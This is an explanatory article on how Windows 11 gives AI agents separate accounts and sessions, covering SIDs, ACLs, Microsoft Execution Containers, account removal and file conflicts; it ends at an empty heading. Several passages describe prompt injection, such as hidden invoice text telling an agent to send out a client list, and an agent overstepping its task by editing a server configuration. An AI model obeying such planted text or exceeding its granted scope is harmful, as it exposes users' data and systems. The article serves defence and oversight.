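# Separate accounts and parallel sessions for AI agents on personal computers: administration, auditing and control

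## Accounts, sessions and permissions, and why agents are being given their own

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as opening files, running commands or clicking in apps. On a personal computer, an agent has usually run under the account of the person who started it, with access to all of that person's files and the same rights. In October 2025, Microsoft announced an arrangement for Windows 11 in which an agent has its own operating-system user account (an agent account) and works in a separate logged-on environment (an agent session) while the owner keeps using the machine.

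Computers have used accounts, permissions and sessions for decades to separate the people who share them. Microsoft has reused largely the same mechanisms to separate an AI agent from the person it works for. How much this achieves depends on what those mechanisms check.

### One computer with several accounts

In a small accounting firm, for example, Maria, a bookkeeper, might use a laptop every day, while Tom, who maintains the firm's computers, signs in occasionally to repair something. Each has a user account, which Windows uses to identify them at sign-in and to store their settings, rights and personal files separately. Windows identifies each account by its security identifier (SID) rather than its name. The SID is a unique value assigned when the account is created, and it begins with something like S-1-5-21 and ends with a number for the individual account. If Tom deleted Maria's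 account and created another with the same name, the new account would have a different SID and would not inherit her access to her old files.

When Maria signs in, Windows builds an access token. The token holds her SID, the SIDs of the groups she belongs to, and her privileges, which are rights over the whole machine, such as shutting it down. Every program she starts runs with a copy of that token, and so do any programs those programs start.

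When a program tries to open a file, Windows compares the SIDs in the program's token with the file's access control list (ACL). Every file and folder has an ACL, whose entries identify accounts or groups by SID and specify whether each may read, write or delete. Suppose the ACL of a folder named Payroll lets Tom read and write and lets the group Managers read. If Maria's spreadsheet program tries to open a file there, Windows finds no entry that matches her token and refuses access. An entry can also deny access outright, and a denial normally overrides a grant. For ordinary desktop programs, the check doesn't consider which program is making the request, so a spreadsheet, a browser and an AI agent all get the same access if they run with Maria's token.

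Maria has a standard account. She can run programs and change her own files and settings, but she cannot alter the system or read Tom's documents. Tom has an administrator account and can do both, though his programs normally start with a reduced token and get the full one only after he confirms a prompt. ACLs protect Maria's files well from other standard accounts but rather weakly from Tom, because an administrator can take ownership of any file and rewrite its ACL.

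If Tom signs in while Maria is still signed in, the laptop has two sessions. A session is one logged-on working environment with its own desktop, clipboard and running programs. The screen shows Tom's session while Maria's programs keep running out of sight. Windows Central's *Microsoft just revealed how Windows 11 is evolving into an agentic OS* compared the agent session to a PC with several user accounts, where the agent runs its apps in parallel with the user.

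Accounts and sessions are separate, though they usually come together. For example, Tom can run a program under his own account inside Maria's session, and it will open Tom's files while sharing Maria's screen and clipboard. An agent's account determines which files and settings it may access, while its session determines whose desktop it sees and whether it has to share a mouse with Maria.

Larger firms have one more layer, an endpoint management service, because their IT departments can't manage hundreds of laptops one by one. An endpoint is any computer or phone that staff use and the organisation manages. Microsoft's service, Intune, sends rules to each machine and collects reports on whether the machine follows them. Entra, Microsoft's identity service, can then block machines that break the rules from accessing company data. According to *Microsoft Ignite 2026*, by the independent Windows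 administrator Burgerhout (2026), administrators already use this process for rules on operating-system versions and disk encryption.

### When an agent runs as the user

Now Maria installs an agent and asks it to sort supplier invoices into folders. Because she started it, it has her token. IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* explains that a program inherits the permissions of the account that launched it, and that if the agent calls PowerShell or Python, those processes can also use whatever that account can reach, unless some other control prevents it. The job needs only one folder, but the agent can open all of Maria's documents, the network drives she can access, and the data her browser stores for her.

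Maria's spreadsheet program has the same reach, but few people worry about it because its makers settled its behaviour before they shipped it. An agent is less predictable. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) explains that an agent's behaviour often takes shape at runtime, when the model writes new code for each prompt and chains several operations together. Nobody reviews that code before it runs. Microsoft concludes that an agent should be able to do useful work without the full authority of the user's session.

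An agent can cause damage even when no attacker is involved. Microsoft's *Microsoft Execution Containers* (2026) describes a coding agent told to update a website. The agent needs to read and write the site's source files, and it may need to read the live server's configuration to learn how the site is deployed. It might then edit that configuration as the quickest way to finish, and break the site. The edit is a sensible way to complete the task, but the developer never meant to allow it. The long-standing principle of least privilege guards against this by giving a program or account only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it.

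The version of this problem that involves an attacker is older than language models. Norm Hardy described it in 1988 in *The Confused Deputy*, a short article about a compiler at the time-sharing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in its own system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and when one user typed the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote the records. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions. In Hardy's account, the compiler acted on authority from both the user who called it and the operators who had given it its permission, and it had no way to specify whose authority it was using for a particular write.

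Maria's agent is in the same position as the compiler. A supplier's invoice may contain white text on a white background with an instruction to send the client list to some address. If the agent follows it, the attack, known as prompt injection, succeeds. Microsoft uses the term cross-prompt injection for malicious content in documents or on screen that overrides an agent's instructions. *Securing AI agents on Windows* (Microsoft, 2025) lists data theft and malware installation among the possible results. The attacker doesn't need an account on the laptop, because the agent runs as Maria, who is allowed to read the client list, and so the ACL check passes.

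An agent is in one respect a worse deputy than Hardy's compiler, because any of the free text it reads might mislead it. The compiler did exactly what its programmers wrote, and they could have fixed it by adding a check on that one file name.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a single object that both names a file and confers the right to use it. To get debugging output, a user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and nobody outside the billing office would have had one for the billing file. A separate account gives coarser control. If the agent account appears in the ACL of the invoice folder and nowhere else among Maria's files, the agent cannot reach the client list, whatever instructions the invoice contains. The account limits the damage a misled agent can do, but the agent is still as easy to mislead as before when it works in the invoice folder.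 The later discussion of attacks covers the evidence on how likely an agent is to be misled.

Running an agent under the user's account also makes it harder to tell from the records who did what. If a client's file disappears and Tom has switched on auditing for the folder, Windows keeps an entry with the SID of the account that deleted the file and the name of the program used. The SID is Maria's whether she or the agent deleted the file. The program's name might show which of them did it, but not if the agent worked through PowerShell, which Maria can open too. Microsoft's October 2025 post presents a separate agent account as the solution, since apps that the agent drives then run under a SID that no person uses.

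Windows can also distinguish an agent from its user without a separate account. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes coding agents that stay in the user's own session, where Windows can tag the processes and tokens they create. However, any tool that needs to tell the agent from the user needs new support for those tags. A separate account requires less new support, because every ACL and security log on the laptop already uses SIDs.

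The drawback of a separate account is that it starts with none of Maria's documents, program settings or saved sign-ins, so somebody has to grant the agent whatever the task requires. This may be too inconvenient for a coding agent, which constantly uses the developer's own tools. In June 2026, Microsoft recommended a lighter restriction for coding agents, one that confines a process within the user's environment, and reserved separate sessions for long-running work and for automation that needs a desktop. The strongest form of separation is a full virtual machine. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), the support page for the first preview, claims that a separate session is more efficient than a virtual machine for common operations, but gives no measurements.

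### Programs that already had accounts

Operating systems have long given programs their own accounts. On Unix and Linux, a web server commonly runs under an account such as www-data, which no person uses to sign in, so an intruder who takes over the server gets access only to that account's few files. Windows has service accounts for the same purpose, such as Local Service and Network Service, and runs its services in a separate session from any user's desktop. Android assigns a separate Linux user ID to every app at installation. Because a phone typically has one owner, these IDs mostly separate programs from each other. None of these precedents fits an agent exactly. A web server needs almost nothing that belongs to a particular person, and a phone app mostly manages its own data. An agent works on its user's files, sometimes through the windows of the user's own apps, so its account starts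 out isolated and becomes useful only as someone grants it access.

### From announcement to product

Microsoft announced agent accounts on 16 October 2025, together with Copilot Actions, an experimental agent that clicks, types and scrolls through apps on the user's behalf. Microsoft promised that the agent would have a separate standard account, created only after the user turned the feature on, and would work in a contained session that Microsoft calls an agent workspace. Neither was available to testers at the time. Microsoft said support for Entra identities would follow "soon".

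The workspace began to reach Windows Insiders, the volunteers who run pre-release builds, on 17 November 2025. A day later, at its Ignite conference, Microsoft presented its agent platform for Windows to business customers (*Preparing for what's next*, 2025). The setting was off by default, and only an administrator, who on Maria's laptop would have been Tom, could turn it on. It then applied to everyone with an account on the machine.

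On 5 December 2025 Microsoft updated the support page to cover connectors, which are programs that offer an agent tools or data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Connectors could now run inside the workspace. Preview builds from 26100.7344 onwards also had a settings page for each agent. Previously, one switch controlled access to six personal folders, including Documents and Downloads. The new page let users choose, for each agent, whether to always allow access to those folders, have Windows ask each time, or deny access.

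Microsoft then announced an early preview of Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) on 2 June 2026. MXC is a software layer that lets developers declare what an agent may access and has the operating system enforce those limits. The preview initially offered process containers, which restrict a process inside the user's own session, and session containers, which run the agent in its own Windows session under its own account. The first release of session containers supported only non-interactive sessions, whereas the older workspace had given agents a desktop to click in. By 7 July, when Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to keep your AI agents from going rogue* (2026) covered MXC, developers could download the preview from GitHub. As of June 2026, Microsoft's project page there listed the ordinary Windows 11 version 24H2 as the minimum for process containers and a much newer Insider build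 for session containers. The page also described a session life cycle that runs from provisioning (creation) to deprovisioning (removal), which the next section covers.

Windows 11 version 26H2, the feature release for the second half of 2026, seems to matter little for agents so far. Help Net Security's *Windows settings backup is on by default starting with Windows 11 26H2* (2026) reported a change on 10 November that concerns backup of a user's settings. Process containers had already run on the two-year-old 24H2 since the preview.

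MXC's containment became generally available on 7 October 2026, but many of the identity and management controls meant to accompany it did not. Microsoft's post uses "soon" for the Entra support that will help distinguish an agent's activity from a person's, and for the controls of Agent 365, its service for supervising agents across an organisation. Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) also lists the identity controls and the Intune policies as coming later, and Millward (2026), in *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy*, reported on 9 October that the Intune policies for process containers were still to come. The French technology site Clubic points out that MXC protects users only if an app's maker has built it in, and only during tasks the app runs inside a container. GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex had built it in by October, and Anthropic's Claude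 Code was listed among those to follow.

At Ignite in November 2026, Microsoft shifted its emphasis to administration. Microsoft (2026) opened its Intune announcement of 17 November with the need to govern where AI runs and what it can access. In *Microsoft Expands Windows Security for AI and Enterprise IT*, Noureen (2026) thought the company was positioning MXC as a governance framework for business. The main Intune feature announced detects agents on managed machines, so that a laptop with an unapproved agent can lose access to company data. That feature was in preview, and Burgerhout found that almost everything else in the Intune and Windows 365 announcements was too. He advised treating the private previews as a sign of Microsoft's direction rather than including them in a rollout plan.

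The fate of the original agent workspace is less clear than this sequence suggests. No announcement has come to light that Microsoft withdrew it or released it generally under that name, and the support page still called it a preview in June 2026. The design now also appears in two other places. Microsoft's developer documentation from the same month, marked as pre-release, stated that connectors in the Windows registry of agent tools run by default in an "agent session", a separate Windows session under a separate agent account. MXC's session container also combines a separate session with a separate account. Clubic, which places MXC after the workspace in a single line of development, describes the October version as having its own account and graphical environment, with a desktop and clipboard separate from the user's. On this evidence, the separate account and session have continued beyond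 the original preview, while the name "agent workspace" is falling out of use. Statements about the workspace from late 2025 therefore describe a preview and may not hold for a session container of late 2026.

### Microsoft's goals and principles for agents

The support page for the preview sets out three goals and six principles, and they give a standard against which to judge the product. The goals, reworded, are these:

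- Non-repudiation: it is possible to observe everything an agent does and to tell it apart from what the user does.
- Confidentiality: an agent that collects or uses a person's protected data guards it at least as strictly as the standards for that data require.
- Authorization: the user approves every request for their data and every action the agent takes.

The principles go into more detail:

1. Agents act autonomously and are open to attack like any other user or piece of software, so it must be possible to contain what they do.
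2. Agents must produce logs of their activity, and Windows should be able to verify that activity against a log that reveals tampering.
3. Users should have a way to supervise an agent: to review the steps of a plan, approve it and watch it run. The agent must be able to stop and ask for a decision.
4. Agents work under least privilege. They never get more rights than the user who started them, and no administrative rights. Their permissions are narrow, specific and limited in time, and they may reach sensitive data such as card numbers only in situations the user has authorised.
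5. Only the owner for whom the agent acts should have special access to it. Administrators and the system's own accounts should not.
6. Windows helps agents to process data only for clearly defined purposes, in line with Microsoft's privacy and responsible-AI commitments.

An agent account helps directly with only some of these. It provides a boundary for containment and a SID for the logs, but it does not by itself show Maria a plan or make a log tamper-resistant. The fifth principle conflicts with the way Windows works, since Tom, as an administrator, can ordinarily take over any file on the machine. The authorization goal allows no exceptions as worded, but from December 2025 the settings page offered "Allow always", which turns a single approval into a standing one.

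Microsoft's announcement of 16 October 2025 gave a different list of four principles: distinct accounts for agents, limited privileges that the user can revoke, privacy by design, and a trusted signature on every agent that integrates with Windows, so that Microsoft can block bad ones. Unlike the list of six, it includes a signature requirement but does not call for a tamper-evident log.

A separate account makes it harder to enforce the rule that an agent may never exceed its user's permissions. An agent that runs under Maria's account can open only what she can. A separate agent account has its own SID, and ordinary ACLs don't tie its rights to hers. According to the support page, agent accounts can reach any folder open to all authenticated users. If Tom has shared a folder with all authenticated users but added an entry that denies Maria access, the normal ACL rules allow her agent to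 read files there that she cannot.

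## How an agent account is created, used and removed

Tom set up Maria's account once, and it will probably last as long as the laptop, whereas an agent account may exist only for the length of one command. When Microsoft published the MXC source code in June 2026, *MXC Internals* (Holmwood, 2026) traced the calls that create, use and remove such an account in a session container. At the time, Microsoft described session containers on its project page as experimental, required developers to switch them on explicitly, and warned them not to treat any MXC profile as a security boundary.

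MXC sends its requests to a Windows component, IsoSessionApp.dll, which creates the account. Maria's standard account has no right to create other accounts, so this component must act with higher rights than the app that calls it. Microsoft had not yet released the component when Holmwood wrote, so the published code shows what an app requests and receives, but not everything that Windows does in between.

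### From registration to removal

The app that runs Maria's invoice agent could use a session container in two ways. In the simpler one, the app supplies a single command, and each time MXC creates an account, runs the command and deletes the account. In the other, the app controls five phases itself (provision, start, exec, stop and deprovision) and can keep the account for hours or days before deprovisioning it. Both ways rely on the same series of calls to Windows.

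MXC first loads the Windows component. If the machine's build doesn't include it, or the feature is off, loading fails and MXC returns a "service unavailable" error. No account exists yet, so there is nothing to clean up. If loading succeeds, `RegisterApp` records the calling app with Windows. Repeating this call has no further effect.

`AddUserAsync` then requests a new agent user. Windows chooses the account's name and returns it, but MXC uses the name only in its logs. Every later call refers to the account by a separate identifier, the provision ID. An app that manages the phases itself must save this ID where it will survive a crash, because the app can't request the account's removal without it.

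The new account can't open Maria's folders, so the app passes a list of the ones it needs to `ShareFolderBatchAsync`, and Windows adds the agent's SID to their ACLs. Each grant also covers everything inside the folder, so MXC first removes whole drives and system folders such as C:\Windows from the list. An app that requests all of drive C gets no error until the agent fails to open a file.

`StartSessionAsync` takes the account and starts a session for it. In the first release this session was non-interactive, so an agent could not use it to click through the windows of an accounting program.

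To start the agent's program, the app calls `RunProcessWithOptionsAsync` with the command, the working directory, a time limit, the environment variables, and where the program's input and output should go. Windows returns an object that represents the running process. MXC takes the input, output and error streams from that object and copies text between them and its own streams, so the app in Maria's session can read a list of sorted invoices printed by a program in the agent's session. MXC then waits for the process to end and passes on its exit code.

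Many everyday failures are likely to happen at this step. The program may run past its time limit, or the agent may not be able to find it. Many Windows programs install into one user's profile, and the agent can't run a copy of Python installed in Maria's. Missing permissions may also be hard to diagnose. MXC can report the accesses it refused, but according to Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi*, only for process containers on Windows.

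Developers often keep access keys in environment variables. If an app passes all its variables to the agent, the agent gets those keys regardless of any access control list (ACL).

`StopSessionAsync` ends the session. In the earlier agent workspace preview, an open agent session kept Windows from sleeping as long as Copilot had an active conversation. A user who tried to shut down might also see a warning that someone else was still using the PC and could lose unsaved work. Microsoft advised users to close the conversation or quit Copilot from the system tray.

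Finally, `RemoveUserAsync` deletes the account. The app's registration remains, because MXC deliberately doesn't use the Windows call that cancels it. All the session containers that an app runs at the same time share one registration, so cancelling it when the first container finished would tear down the others.

### What the new SID withholds

Holmwood lists four things that Windows withholds by default from a program with the agent's SID: Maria's profile, registry settings, encrypted secrets and logon token.

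Maria's profile is the folder C:\Users\Maria. It holds her documents, her desktop and a hidden subfolder where programs keep data such as browsing history and downloaded mail. The folder's ACL normally gives access only to Maria, the system and administrators.

Windows also keeps each account's settings in a separate part of the registry, which programs open under the name HKEY_CURRENT_USER. The "current user" is the account the program runs under, so when the agent opens the firm's accounting program, the program may start as if newly installed, without Maria's templates or the address of the firm's server.

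Many programs encrypt saved passwords and keys through the Windows Data Protection API (DPAPI), which can tie the encryption to one user's sign-in credentials. If an ACL failed to stop the agent from copying a file Maria had protected this way, the agent still couldn't decrypt the contents under its own account. But DPAPI also lets a program encrypt a secret for the whole machine. Any account on the laptop that can read such a secret can normally decrypt it, so giving the agent a separate SID doesn't protect the secret.

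The logon token represents Maria's sign-in, which lets her open the firm's file server without typing her password again. An account that exists only on her laptop has no such sign-in, and the file server wouldn't recognise it.

An app can undo part of this separation by requesting more folders. MXC's filter blocks requests for C:\Users, the parent of all the profiles, but Holmwood's list of blocked folders doesn't include individual profiles. It seems an app could request Maria's whole profile, and the agent could then read the files her browser keeps there. The agent still couldn't read any passwords that the browser had encrypted for her alone.

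The agent account also has resources of its own. Microsoft states in its pre-release documentation that connectors running in an agent session can read and write the agent's own files and registry, start other programs in that session, and use the internet. Maria's invoice agent could therefore copy an invoice into its own profile and upload it from there.

### Accounts on the PC and identities in Entra

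The account described so far exists only on Maria's laptop. In June 2026 Microsoft said that a session could use either a local identity like this one or a cloud identity that an organisation provisions through Entra.

The firm doesn't have to prepare anything for a local account. The app makes one call, Windows generates a name, and the account doesn't have to be registered on a server. An Entra identity takes more work because it has to exist before the laptop can use it. A Microsoft developer guide describes how an organisation creates an "agent user", a type of Entra account meant for agents. The organisation first needs a blueprint, which is a template for a kind of agent, and an agent identity to be the new user's parent. A program then sends a request to Microsoft Graph, the web interface to Microsoft's cloud services, with a sign-in name, a mail alias and the parent's ID. The program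 has to authenticate as the blueprint and have a specific permission to create users under such a parent.

If the agent needs to use email, Teams or SharePoint, the organisation must also buy it a Microsoft 365 licence. In May 2026 the Graph request for creating agent users was still in beta, and Microsoft had not announced when it would leave beta.

The MXC code of June 2026 already had a route for Entra agents. Newer versions of two calls, `AddUserAsync2` and `StartSessionAsync2`, forward a short-lived sign-in token to Windows. The token comes from Web Account Manager, the Windows component that obtains such tokens for apps. Anyone who holds the token can generally use it until it expires, so MXC doesn't store it and blanks it out in debugging output. According to *Microsoft Execution Containers*, Entra support for agents was still to come in October.

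Removal probably differs between the two kinds of identity too. Deleting a local account removes the agent's only identity. An Entra agent user is a separate record in the organisation's directory, so deleting an account on one laptop would presumably leave it in place.

### How privileged the agent's token is

A separate SID keeps the agent out of Maria's files, but it doesn't limit what the agent can do to the rest of the machine, since an administrator account has a separate SID too. That limit depends on the agent's groups and privileges, which its token also contains.

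MXC specifies the restrictions on a process container in code that anyone can read. For a session container, it passes the command to Windows, which runs it with whatever token the closed component supplies, so MXC doesn't set the restrictions. Holmwood could not determine from the code whether the agent's account is an ordinary local one, with access to everything open to the Users and Authenticated Users groups, or a more restricted one.

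On a standard Windows installation, a folder that Tom creates at the top level of drive C, such as C:\Clients, inherits an ACL entry that lets all authenticated users change the files in it. An ordinary agent account could therefore read and alter the accounting firm's client files there without further approval, though a more restricted account might not be able to.

Windows gives some service accounts the privilege of impersonating users who connect to them, and attackers have repeatedly used it to take full control of a machine. An agent that sorts invoices does not need this privilege, but the published code does not rule out an agent account having it.

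Microsoft promised standard accounts for the older workspace, which suggests that session containers use ordinary accounts too. But Microsoft also said it would add stricter rules for agent accounts in later releases, so a session container from late 2026 may have a more restricted token than the workspace did.

General availability does not appear to have settled the question. Microsoft removed the warning about security boundaries from the project page on 6 October 2026 and released the first stable version of the developer kit the next day. *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a set of personal notes on the project, records both changes and adds that no backend (the part of MXC that carries out each type of isolation) changed when Microsoft removed the warning. IlSoftware.it and Clubic report that a session container has its own Windows account, which was already clear in June. No known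 published statement lists the groups and privileges in that account's token.

Tom could check this on a particular laptop by running the Windows command `whoami /all` inside a session container. The command prints the SID, groups and privileges of the account that runs it. It would be worth repeating the check after major updates, because Microsoft can change the token without changing the published code.

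### When removal fails

Windows keeps an agent's account in a local database, its profile in C:\Users with a matching record in the registry, and its permissions in the ACLs of every folder shared with it. A complete removal has to delete all four, and any of them can be left behind.

The support page for the workspace preview lists one such failure, on builds from 26220.7262 onwards. It affects organisations that use Endpoint Privilege Management, an Intune feature that lets people with standard accounts run approved programs with administrator rights. On their machines, Intune-managed profiles for the agent accounts may remain after users close a Copilot Actions conversation or exit the app. The profiles' names typically end in an underscore and a dollar sign, and they appear in C:\Users next to the agent accounts' own folders. Microsoft offers no workaround and says only that it is working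 on a fix.

The known issue concerns the workspace, not MXC's session containers, but something similar could happen with the containers. Companies run many tools, including backup and security software, that create data for each new account on a machine. Removing an agent account is unlikely to undo everything these tools set up for it.

A crash or power cut could also interrupt the sequence before the last call. MXC has safeguards against this for one type of process container, in which it temporarily changes the ACLs of the user's own files. It records each entry it adds and removes the entries when the run ends, even if the program fails or the user stops it with Ctrl+C. The next time MXC starts, it looks for entries that an earlier run left behind. Holmwood describes no equivalent for session containers. If Maria's laptop loses power while her agent is working, the account, its profile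 and its folder permissions may still be there when the laptop restarts. Whether Windows then removes them depends on the closed component.

Suppose Maria leaves the firm and Tom gives her laptop to Ana, a new bookkeeper. How a leftover affects Ana depends on its type.

An orphaned account is the most serious, because its SID still works and any folder permissions it received remain valid. If a program later runs under the account, it can use all of them. Ana couldn't normally start such a program from her own standard account, but an intruder with administrator rights could, and the logs would attribute the intruder's activity to an agent. The account is also a nuisance for Tom, because Windows made up its name and he may not be able to tell whether an agent still needs it.

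An orphaned profile has no account to run programs, but it may still contain data. Maria's agent might have saved copies of invoices there, along with downloads and temporary files. The folder's ACL would normally keep Ana out, but Tom could open it, and so could anyone who removed the laptop's disk if the firm hadn't encrypted it. If Tom deleted Maria's own profile, her client data could remain in the agent's. Leftover profiles could also take up a growing amount of space if an app creates a new account for every command. Microsoft has not said what the leftover Intune profiles contain.

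A permission entry left behind by a deleted account is mostly harmless, because no new account gets the old security identifier (SID) and inherits the access. The entry appears in the folder's security settings as a SID instead of a name. Permissions granted on a shared folder extend to everything below it, so deleting one agent account could leave such entries on thousands of files. An administrator couldn't tell from the SID alone whether it had belonged to an agent or a former employee.

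Tom can remove all these leftovers by hand after checking that no agent is still running. For profiles, he should use the User Profiles window in the system settings, which deletes both the folder and its registry record. Deleting the folder in File Explorer leaves the record behind. Before he deletes an orphaned account, he should write down its SID so he can recognise it later in ACLs and old log entries.

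## Running in parallel: what the agent's session shares with the user's

While an agent session is open, Maria's laptop runs two sets of programs, one under her account and one under the agent's. Neither set can access the other's windows, but both use the same disk, network connection and battery.

### How two sessions run at once

Windows gives each session a number, the session ID, and records which programs belong to it. The processor switches between running programs in every session many times a second, so Maria's spreadsheet and the agent's script run side by side.

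The laptop has one screen and one keyboard, and Windows connects them to one session at a time. Ordinary Windows 11 has long let several people stay signed in, but only the person at the keyboard could use a desktop. Several people could work at once only on Windows Server or the multi-session edition that Microsoft offers in its Azure cloud. An agent doesn't need the physical screen or keyboard, because its programs can draw their windows in memory, the agent works from pictures of them, and software generates its clicks and keystrokes.

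Microsoft's *Remote Desktop Sessions* describes how Windows keeps such sessions apart when people connect from other computers. Each session has its own interactive window station, an object that holds a clipboard and a set of desktops. It normally has three desktops, one for signing in, one for the screen saver and one where programs open their windows. Every interactive window station is named WinSta0, but Maria's and the agent's are separate objects with different contents.

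Unlike the older workspace, session containers did not at first give agents a usable desktop. In June 2026 Microsoft promised only "additional capabilities" in later releases, and in July Help Net Security reported the same limit. Agents had a usable desktop by the general release on 7 October. Clubic describes them using applications on it, and ilSoftware.it presents session containers as the option for agents that need a graphical interface. It is unclear which build added the desktop.

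Session containers no longer require an Insider build. According to ilSoftware.it, they need at least build 26100.9550 on Windows 11 24H2, 26200.9550 on 25H2 or 26300.9550 on 26H2. On 24H2 and 25H2, process containers work from revision 9278, so a laptop that is a few updates behind may support process containers but not session containers.

### Attacks that a separate session blocks

According to Microsoft, separate sessions mitigate UI spoofing, input injection and data leaks between sessions. Suppose, for example, that Maria's agent reads a misleading invoice and runs a malicious script as a result.

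If the agent shares Maria's desktop, the script can carry out UI spoofing by drawing a window that imitates the Windows password prompt, or by covering the text of a real warning with something harmless. From a separate session, the script can open the same window only on the agent's desktop, where Maria isn't looking. It can still send her a false message, because the host app she deals with directly shows her text from the agent, and that text could ask for her password.

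Input injection uses the same ability that lets an agent operate apps. Windows lets a program generate clicks and keystrokes that other programs on the desktop treat much like real ones. On Maria's desktop, the misled agent could type into a banking page where she is already signed in, or click "Allow" on a prompt asking whether the agent may open another folder. Clicks from a separate session reach only that session's desktop, so the agent can't answer prompts meant for Maria. According to Microsoft's documentation, connectors in an agent session also can't access the user's windows or run programs that modify the user's session. A separate session helps Maria even when nobody is attacking her, because the agent no longer competes with her for the mouse.

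Data can leak through the clipboard and screenshots. When Maria copies a password, other programs on her desktop can generally read it from the clipboard. An agent that works from screenshots may also capture a payroll email open beside the invoices. In its own session, the agent has a separate clipboard, and its screenshots show its own desktop instead of Maria's. But the agent can still read the payroll email if Maria saves it in a folder she has shared with the agent.

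Microsoft claims only that separate sessions "mitigate" these problems, and its support page for the preview describes the workspace as limiting, rather than preventing, the agent's view of the user's desktop activity.

Process containers leave the agent's programs in Maria's session, so they have to handle the same problems by blocking individual actions. Holmwood found separate switches in the MXC code for reading the clipboard, writing to it, injecting input and several other actions. MXC omits the input-injection limit on Windows builds too old to support it. A separate session doesn't have to block each action on Maria's desktop, because the agent's programs are not on it.

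However, some of an agent's tools may run outside its session. According to Microsoft's June 2026 documentation, connectors distributed as MCP bundles, a packaging format for such tools, could not run in an agent session. A Windows setting meant for testing, "Reduce protections for agent connectors", let connectors run with more access. A connector that runs in Maria's session can reach her desktop even if the agent calling it has its own session.

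### What both sessions still use

When Maria shares a folder with her agent, the agent works in the original folder. If it deletes a file, Maria loses the file too. The two sessions also share free disk space, so a large download by the agent could leave Maria unable to save her work.

The two sessions also share a network connection. They appear to the office router as one computer, and if Maria connects to the firm's virtual private network, the agent's traffic may go through it too, depending on how Tom has set it up. Programs on the same machine can also exchange data through a local network address, which Windows doesn't normally limit to one session. If the firm's accounting program runs a database on the laptop that doesn't require a password, the agent may be able to connect to it. A separate desktop doesn't prevent this, but a firewall rule or a more restricted token for the agent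 might.

In the workspace preview, agents could by default use any app installed for all users. Maria and the agent can each run a copy of Excel with their own settings, but both copies come from the same program files, so an update affects both. Microsoft advised people who wanted to limit agents' access to apps to install them for particular users or specifically for their agents. Many background services run once for the whole machine, so the agent's print jobs pass through the same print service as Maria's.

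The two sessions also share the computer's processor and memory. Microsoft says a workspace's use of them rises and falls with the agent's activity, but gives no figures. Its guidance for Azure's multi-session Windows says the number of sessions a machine can support depends on its processors, memory, disk and graphics, and on how people use their apps, and recommends that customers test their own workloads. The same constraints apply to a laptop, where a second browser and a second copy of Excel could be noticeable if memory is already short.

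Sleep and shutdown affect the whole machine, which explains why an active Copilot conversation kept Windows awake in the workspace preview. If Maria left her laptop on battery power, expecting it to sleep after ten minutes, an active conversation could drain the battery. But sleep would interrupt the agent's work, so the laptop has to stay awake for an agent to finish a long task overnight.

The preview's shutdown warning, "Someone else is still using this PC", doesn't mention an agent. Windows shows the same warning when another person is signed in, so Maria might reasonably think Tom had connected to her laptop.

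In the same list of known issues, Microsoft promised a fix for the leftover Intune profiles but not for these two effects, perhaps because it regards them as a consequence of having a second active session. The list covers Copilot Actions in the preview, and session containers released since then may behave differently.

### When Maria and the agent edit the same file

In a hypothetical example, a shared folder contains a spreadsheet of suppliers. Maria needs to correct a supplier's bank account number while the agent is adding invoice totals with a script.

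| Time | Maria | Agent | File on disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Answers email | Reads the spreadsheet into memory and closes the file | Version 1 |
| 10:02 | Opens the spreadsheet in Excel | Calculates totals | Version 1 |
| 10:10 | Saves the corrected account number and closes Excel | Still calculates totals | Version 2: new account number, no totals |
| 10:15 | Works on something else | Saves its copy under the same name | Version 3: old account number, with totals |

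Maria and the agent both started from version 1, so the second save erased the changes from the first. Both had write permission, so the ACL allowed both saves. Neither saw an error, so Maria may not find out until the firm pays the wrong account.

Two people can cause the same problem on a shared drive, but it is harder to notice with an agent because Maria can't see that the spreadsheet is in use in the other session. If she had still had the file open in Excel at 10:15, the agent's save would normally have failed, because Excel locks a file while someone is editing it. A poorly designed agent might then save under a new name, leaving Maria with two incomplete spreadsheets.

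A file lock can prevent the conflict if the agent holds it from its first read to its final save. Windows enforces such locks across sessions because both sessions use the same file system. But Maria then couldn't edit the spreadsheet while the agent was working on it, which could take an hour. A lock held only during the save doesn't help, because by then the agent's data is already out of date.

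The agent could instead record the file's modification time, or a fingerprint of its contents, when it reads the file. Before saving, it would lock the file and check whether it had changed. If so, the agent would read the new version and redo its work, or ask Maria what to do. This is usually better for a spreadsheet that people and agents both use often, but the agent's developer has to build it in.

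With a working copy, the agent edits a separate file and Maria decides what to take from it. This is safest if the agent can read the original but not change it. Microsoft's project page for MXC lists separate settings for read-only and read-write paths, which suit this setup. The workspace preview gave agents both read and write access to the personal folders it shared, so protecting the original depended on the agent following its instructions. Somebody also has to merge the two files afterwards, which is fairly easy for program code and tedious for spreadsheets.

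Versioning keeps earlier copies of a file, so Maria can restore her correction. Services such as OneDrive do this automatically for files stored there. Versioning doesn't prevent the loss, and Maria has to notice the error while the version with her correction still exists.

### When a file changes after approval

A similar problem can occur between the user's approval and the agent's action. Suppose the agent asks Maria at 11:00 to approve moving all 40 invoices from the To Pay folder to the Paid folder. She approves and returns to her own work. At 11:10, before the agent has moved them, she puts a disputed invoice in To Pay. The agent then moves 41 invoices, and the disputed one is marked as paid.

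Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, in which something changes after a person or program checks it but before a program acts on it. An attacker can also exploit this gap. If Maria approves running a script and another program changes it before it runs, her approval covers instructions she never saw.

To close the gap, the approval has to refer to something fixed. The agent could list the 40 files by name, record a fingerprint of each, and check the list again just before it acts. For a script, it could run a private copy that no other program can change. The approval could also expire after a few minutes. A general permission to "sort the invoices" covers whatever is in the folder when the agent gets there, and a separate session doesn't narrow it. Permission to open a folder, which the next section covers, also doesn't fix what the folder will contain later.

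### Watching, taking over and stopping

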